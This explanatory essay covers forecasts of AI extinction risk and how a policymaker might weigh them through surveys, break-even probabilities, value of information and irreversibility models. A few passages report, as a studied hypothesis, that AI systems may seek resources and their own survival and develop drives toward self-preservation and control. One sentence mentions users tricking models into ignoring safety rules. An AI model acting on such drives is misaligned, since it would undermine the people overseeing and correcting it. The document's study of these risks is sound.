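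Despite their different estimates, the concerned group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This helps explain why their estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years.

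They also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone, but this explained only part of the gap. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%, still a thirtyfold difference. The rest of the disagreement came from different expectations about what goals AI systems would develop and how well society would respond, and from the sceptics' distrust of long chains of reasoning about events with no precedent.

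Another commenter on the summary thought the sceptics were right to resist the argument, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong and this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Someone else had pointed out that predictions of an unprecedented event have to rely on theory, because history has no examples of it. The sceptics' resistance is some evidence against the theory, but it would be stronger if superforecasters hadn't been so surprised by AI since then.

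Failing to agree is also common in exercises like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. The stalemate over AI therefore doesn't show that either side was unusually closed-minded, let alone which side was wrong.

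### Changes of mind since 2025

Events have changed forecasters' views more than debate did. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how important AI would be by 2040, repeating a question from the previous summer. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

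| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved. The superforecasters' timelines are now slightly earlier than the experts'. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters expect AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030.

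Even the revised forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with that reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but by the time the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

So it would be unfair to accuse the superforecasters of ignoring the evidence, but they haven't necessarily become more afraid. Silver's scale measures how much AI will matter, whether for good or ill, and 70% of superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Earlier timelines should worry sceptics who simply thought 2100 was too soon, but they give less reason for concern to those who expect people to keep control however early AI arrives.

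### Selection, interest and unfamiliar arguments

Since records settle so little, each side tends to explain the other's estimates by its motives or its ignorance.

People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Suppose 1,000 students look into the risk, and 900 conclude that it is 1% while 100 conclude that it is 20%. If 2% of the first group and half of the second make a career of it, the field will have 18 people who estimate 1% and 50 who estimate 20%. Its median will be 20%, even though nine in ten of the students who looked into the risk put it at 1%. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or careless, and the 100 may be right, but the selection makes the field's consensus weak evidence.

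Superforecasters were also selected. They earned the title through accurate forecasts on questions that usually closed within a year or two, and forecasts of little change tend to be accurate over such short periods. In one long-running project, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 130 times as long.

Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in understating the danger, but they also have reasons to overstate it. Talk of danger makes their products sound powerful, and strict rules might burden smaller rivals more. The minister therefore can't tell from their interests which way to correct their estimates, but she can ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

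There is little data on whether industry staff lean one way. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. At most 18 respondents worked in industry, so the difference between them and the academics could easily be chance. The safety researchers clearly differed from both groups, but selection into the field would produce that difference.

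Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In his survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated.

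The correlation was weak, though, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. 51% of experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many seem to accept the idea without knowing its name.

Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 2023 debate is stronger evidence, since the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

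Unfamiliarity is therefore a good reason to discount an expert who has never considered the arguments, but a poor explanation for the whole disagreement. It also affects both sides, since the safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than other respondents about some standard machine learning methods. The survey had a 10% response rate, and those who replied may have been more interested in AI safety than those who didn't.

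### What 2030 could settle

The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, a minister who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should give the experts 90% of her trust. If he doesn't, as both groups expected, her trust in the superforecasters should rise only slightly, from 50% to 52%.

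Most of the questions from the 2023 debate will also have answers by then, including the one about METR, but the two sides may not agree on what the answers mean. One question was about two separate disasters before 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said she would raise her estimate of existential catastrophe to 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median estimate was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. Some people may have reasoned that a disaster humanity survives would frighten governments into acting.

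Forecasters who prove right about AI in 2030 won't necessarily be right about extinction by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute staff leave open how far a minister should trust such forecasters on extinction. She would eventually want to check the extinction forecasts too, but humanity's survival is very weak evidence against a small risk. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the experts put it at 0.02%. If she trusts the two groups equally today and humanity is still alive in 2030, her trust in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to 50.005%.

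Waiting until 2100 would barely help. Survival until then would raise her trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%, because the experts also thought survival was 97% likely. The two sides of the 2023 debate were further apart, with final estimates of 0.12% and 20% for a catastrophe, but reaching 2100 without one would still raise her trust in the sceptics only from 50% to about 56%.

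## Which decisions depend on the estimate

AI experts and superforecasters could agree on what to do about extinction risk even if they never agree on how large it is. Both neighbours in the bicycle example should refuse the lock, even though their estimates of theft differ sixfold. The finance minister can look for similar agreement by working out how high the AI risk would have to be to justify each policy she is considering.

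### The risk with a policy and without it

To judge a policy, a decision-maker needs one estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it. Most surveys report a single overall figure, which takes into account whatever the forecasters expect governments and companies to do.

Suppose two experts both estimate the risk of AI extinction at 3%. One thinks the risk is 5% without a safety law and 1% with it, and that the law has a 50% chance of passing. The other thinks the risk is 3% either way. Although their estimates match, the law would cut the risk by four percentage points if the first expert is right and not at all if the second is.

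A low overall estimate of extinction risk may partly reflect confidence that governments will act, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to do nothing. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Toby Ord has written that his estimates would be substantially higher if he had assumed that efforts to reduce the danger would stay at today's level.

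A conditional estimate avoids this problem by stating what the forecaster should assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a rare example of estimates with and without a policy. The institute asked 46 experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Their median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

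In that scenario, the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year. If each life is worth $10 million, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, so the cut is worth at least $8.5 billion a year, which we couldn't have calculated from the 0.3% figure alone.

Conditional forecasts also stay useful when events surprise the forecasters. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems until after 2030, but the median estimate of the risk if it did was 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, so readers could move their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5% without waiting for another survey.

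The 2026 panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 are also conditional, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The eight-point difference isn't the effect of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder to build than people thought, and AI of that kind might also be less dangerous. A law could slow progress, but it wouldn't make the technology itself harder to build. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, although the forecasts run to 2100, so they don't specify how long a slowdown lasts, and a law might delay AI by three years or by thirty.

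Some of the difference probably comes from speed. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. The medians don't show how many of the eight points are due to speed. To find out, someone would have to describe a particular law and ask for estimates of the risk with and without it.

### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability is the risk at which a policy's expected benefit equals its cost:

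*cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value at stake)*

At $10 million each, the 335 million lives in the United States are worth $3,350 trillion. The costs and effects of the following two policies are invented. A safety programme costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk, so that a risk of 3% becomes 2.97%. It breaks even if the probability of extinction is 0.03% ($10 billion ÷ $33.5 trillion). A delay to advanced AI costs $5 trillion and removes 10% of the risk, so it breaks even at about 1.5% ($5 trillion ÷ $335 trillion).

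The table shows each policy's expected benefit minus its cost, using the medians from earlier surveys. The safety leaders' and AI researchers' figures include disempowerment, and the sceptics' figure includes a collapse of civilisation.

| Whose estimate | Risk | $10 billion programme | $5 trillion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | 25% | +$8.4 trillion | +$79 trillion |
| AI researchers | 5% | +$1.7 trillion | +$12 trillion |
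| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | +$1.0 trillion | +$5.1 trillion |
| Public, asked for percentages | 2% | +$660 billion | +$1.7 trillion |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | +$117 billion | −$3.7 trillion |
| Sceptics in the 2023 debate | 0.12% | +$30 billion | −$4.6 trillion |
| Public, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | −$10 billion | −$5.0 trillion |

All the main median estimates are above the programme's break-even point, so even the sceptics should support it if they accept its assumed effect. Only the public's answer in odds counts against it. The minister can therefore decide on the programme without settling whose estimate is right. The delay is harder to decide because its break-even point lies between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. Trusting the experts wouldn't fully settle it, since their individual answers fall on both sides of that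 point.

The result depends just as much on the policy's effect. If the $10 billion programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, its break-even probability would be about 3%, and the superforecasters and experts would then disagree about whether to fund it. If the delay removed half of the risk, it would break even at 0.3%, and the superforecasters should support it too. People arguing about an AI policy can therefore disagree about whether it would work, even when they seem to be disagreeing about the size of the risk.

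The break-even point for the delay also depends on whose lives are counted. Counting eight billion lives at the same value per life would lower it to about 0.06%, though the calculation would then have to include the costs to other countries as well. Jones's threshold for safety spending is also a break-even probability, as are the highest risks that he and Bostrom would accept for AI's benefits.

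The minister can apply the test to the panel's scenarios. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of Americans would cost $335 trillion, so a $5 trillion delay would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points. That is a little under a fifth of the eight-point difference in risk between rapid and slow progress. She only needs to judge whether a delay could cut the risk by that much, not exactly how much of the difference comes from speed.

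People can also compare the risk with their own threshold. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents to a survey on AI and national security thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Someone who estimates the risk at 2% and tolerates 1% gives the same answer as someone who estimates it at 30% and tolerates 10%. The question therefore reveals agreement about policy that isn't visible from their probabilities alone, though it doesn't establish what they would do instead.

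### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the minister thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be right. The average is 1.69%, just above the delay's break-even point, so she should delay AI. But if she could first find out which estimate was right, she would delay only if it was the experts'.

| Plan | If 0.38% is right | If 3% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
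| Delay AI now | −$3.73 trillion | +$5.05 trillion | +$0.66 trillion |
| Never delay it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out, then decide | 0 | +$5.05 trillion | +$2.53 trillion |

Choosing the delay now has an expected value of about $0.7 trillion. Learning first which group is right would add about $1.9 trillion. This is the value of information, the most she should pay to find out. All of it comes from the even chance of avoiding a delay that would lose $3.73 trillion. The same information is worth nothing for the $10 billion programme, because she should fund it whichever group is right.

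No study will give her a certain answer, but one that identified the right estimate 80% of the time would be worth about $1 trillion. A study that was right less than about 58% of the time would be worthless, because even if it supported the superforecasters' estimate, she would still trust the experts enough to go ahead with the delay.

Surprising news can also leave a decision unchanged. If Bostrom declares by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, the minister's trust in the experts' view of AI progress should rise to 90%, and otherwise it should fall to 48%. If she applied the same trust to their extinction estimate, she should still delay AI in both cases, because the delay is worthwhile whenever her trust in the experts exceeds about 42%. She would therefore gain nothing by waiting to hear from Bostrom.

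Researchers can look for more useful forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about AI, and turned them into forecasting questions. It then asked eight superforecasters how the answers would affect their estimates of extinction by 2100. On average, the questions with answers due in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result is promising, though the group was very small. It measures how far an answer would move a forecast, whereas the minister needs questions whose answers would move her estimate across a break-even point.

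In a 2025 laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the three main tasks, but 6.6% and 5.2% did, respectively.

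After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their forecasts moved closer together, though they had also seen one another's answers. This small drop in the median would reverse the decision on a policy with a break-even probability of 0.25%, but not on one with a break-even probability of 0.05% or 1%.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

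A minister can wait for better evidence only if she can still act on it when it arrives. Economists first worked through this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known about an irreversible step.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that a government can preserve or convert to farmland. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it brings a total benefit of 320. If the forest proves less valuable, preserving it brings 60, but converting it at that point brings 140. With even odds, waiting is worth 230 on average, while committing now to preserve the forest forever is worth 190. If converting it now would bring 200, an analyst who compared only the two immediate choices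 would convert the forest, although waiting is worth 30 more.

The government in this example gains from waiting because it can choose after learning how valuable the forest is. If it would learn nothing, waiting would have no such value. The government doesn't have to be especially cautious to gain from waiting, since it simply chooses the option with the highest average value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that immediate development can still be best, even when it is irreversible, if its benefits are large enough. In the forest example, they would have to exceed 230.

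The minister could wait for evidence before letting companies release a dangerous AI system, or before restricting them. The OECD describes the same difficulty for climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming is hard to reverse. She has to judge which mistake would be harder to correct.

Suppose the $5 trillion delay lasts ten years, costs $500 billion a year and reduces the risk only if it runs its full course. Suppose also that she will learn after one year which estimate is right. Starting the delay immediately and cancelling it if the superforecasters are right would be worth about $2.3 trillion on average, compared with $0.7 trillion for committing to all ten years. Leaving AI unrestricted for that first year would be worth slightly more, about $2.5 trillion, as long as she could still start the delay afterwards. But if there was more than about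 a 10% chance that a dangerous system would arrive during that year, starting the delay immediately would be better.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that every industry could adopt. In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of turning out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, half of the industries already using it can't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so each year without one makes people more confident that none will come. By their formula, the estimated chance of disastrous uses falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

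Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology would also do more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

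Their 20% comes partly from a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. They doubled that figure to include lesser harms. If we put the 2022 tournament's medians into their formula instead, the best time to full adoption changes a lot.

| Starting probability of disaster | Years to full adoption if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | Years if it improves by 3.8% a year |
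|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 | 59 |
| 3% | 18 | 28 |
| 0.38% | 4 | 8 |

On any of these estimates, the industries should adopt the technology in stages, so the disagreement affects only the pace. The eightfold difference between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates becomes roughly a fourfold difference in the number of years. These numbers of years are illustrations, not timetables for AI. A disaster in the model is much milder than extinction, since it costs each affected industry one to five times its output and leaves everyone alive to respond.

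### What waiting costs

A delay also postpones any benefits from AI. The $5 trillion in the example is equivalent to 500,000 lives at $10 million each. If the delay also held up treatments that would have saved that many Americans, its cost would double and its break-even probability would rise to about 3%, the experts' median estimate. Whether the delay is worthwhile can therefore depend as much on the estimate of AI's benefits as on the estimate of its risk.

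Another problem is that rivals may not wait. In MIT Sloan's account of the 272-expert study, Slattery says that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or to invest enough in safety. He thinks laws and treaties may be necessary. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly conclude that companies adopt a risky technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it could do.

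If half the risk came from foreign developers whom the minister couldn't slow down, her delay would remove 5% of the total risk instead of 10%, and the break-even point would again be about 3%. If the delay let less careful developers take the lead, it might increase the risk. If it did, no estimate would justify the delay, and a higher estimate would give her a stronger reason to oppose it.

She also learns less by waiting if the dangers of AI show up only when people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about these dangers over time, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that society learns about them only through adoption, and finds that faster adoption can then be best.

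Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage worth 10 in each. If society could learn nothing along the way, it should adopt AI when the chance of harm is below 10%. If full adoption in the first period would reveal any harm, and people could then stop using AI, Gans's reasoning implies that adoption is worthwhile up to about an 18% chance of harm, because the first period works as an experiment. But if people couldn't stop, immediate full adoption would be best only below about 5%.

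The 5% case is the better guide to extinction, because no one would survive to learn from the outcome. Using AI can still reveal warning signs before then, but finding them may take much less than full adoption. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling for oil. A company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a site holds enough oil, but it doesn't have to develop the whole field, and scientists can often study the environmental harm without any drilling.

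*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. A regulator would first decide whether to release a system straight to the public or require a trial in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. A trial would give the minister evidence at lower risk, provided the system behaved in the trial as it would outside.

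In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a case in which society learns both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far developers may scale it up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what developers have learned or how far their interests differ from society's.

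With a cap like this, the minister would not have to choose immediately between banning AI and allowing it without limits. She would still need a probability to decide how high to set the cap, and the model assumes that the regulator and the developer already share one.
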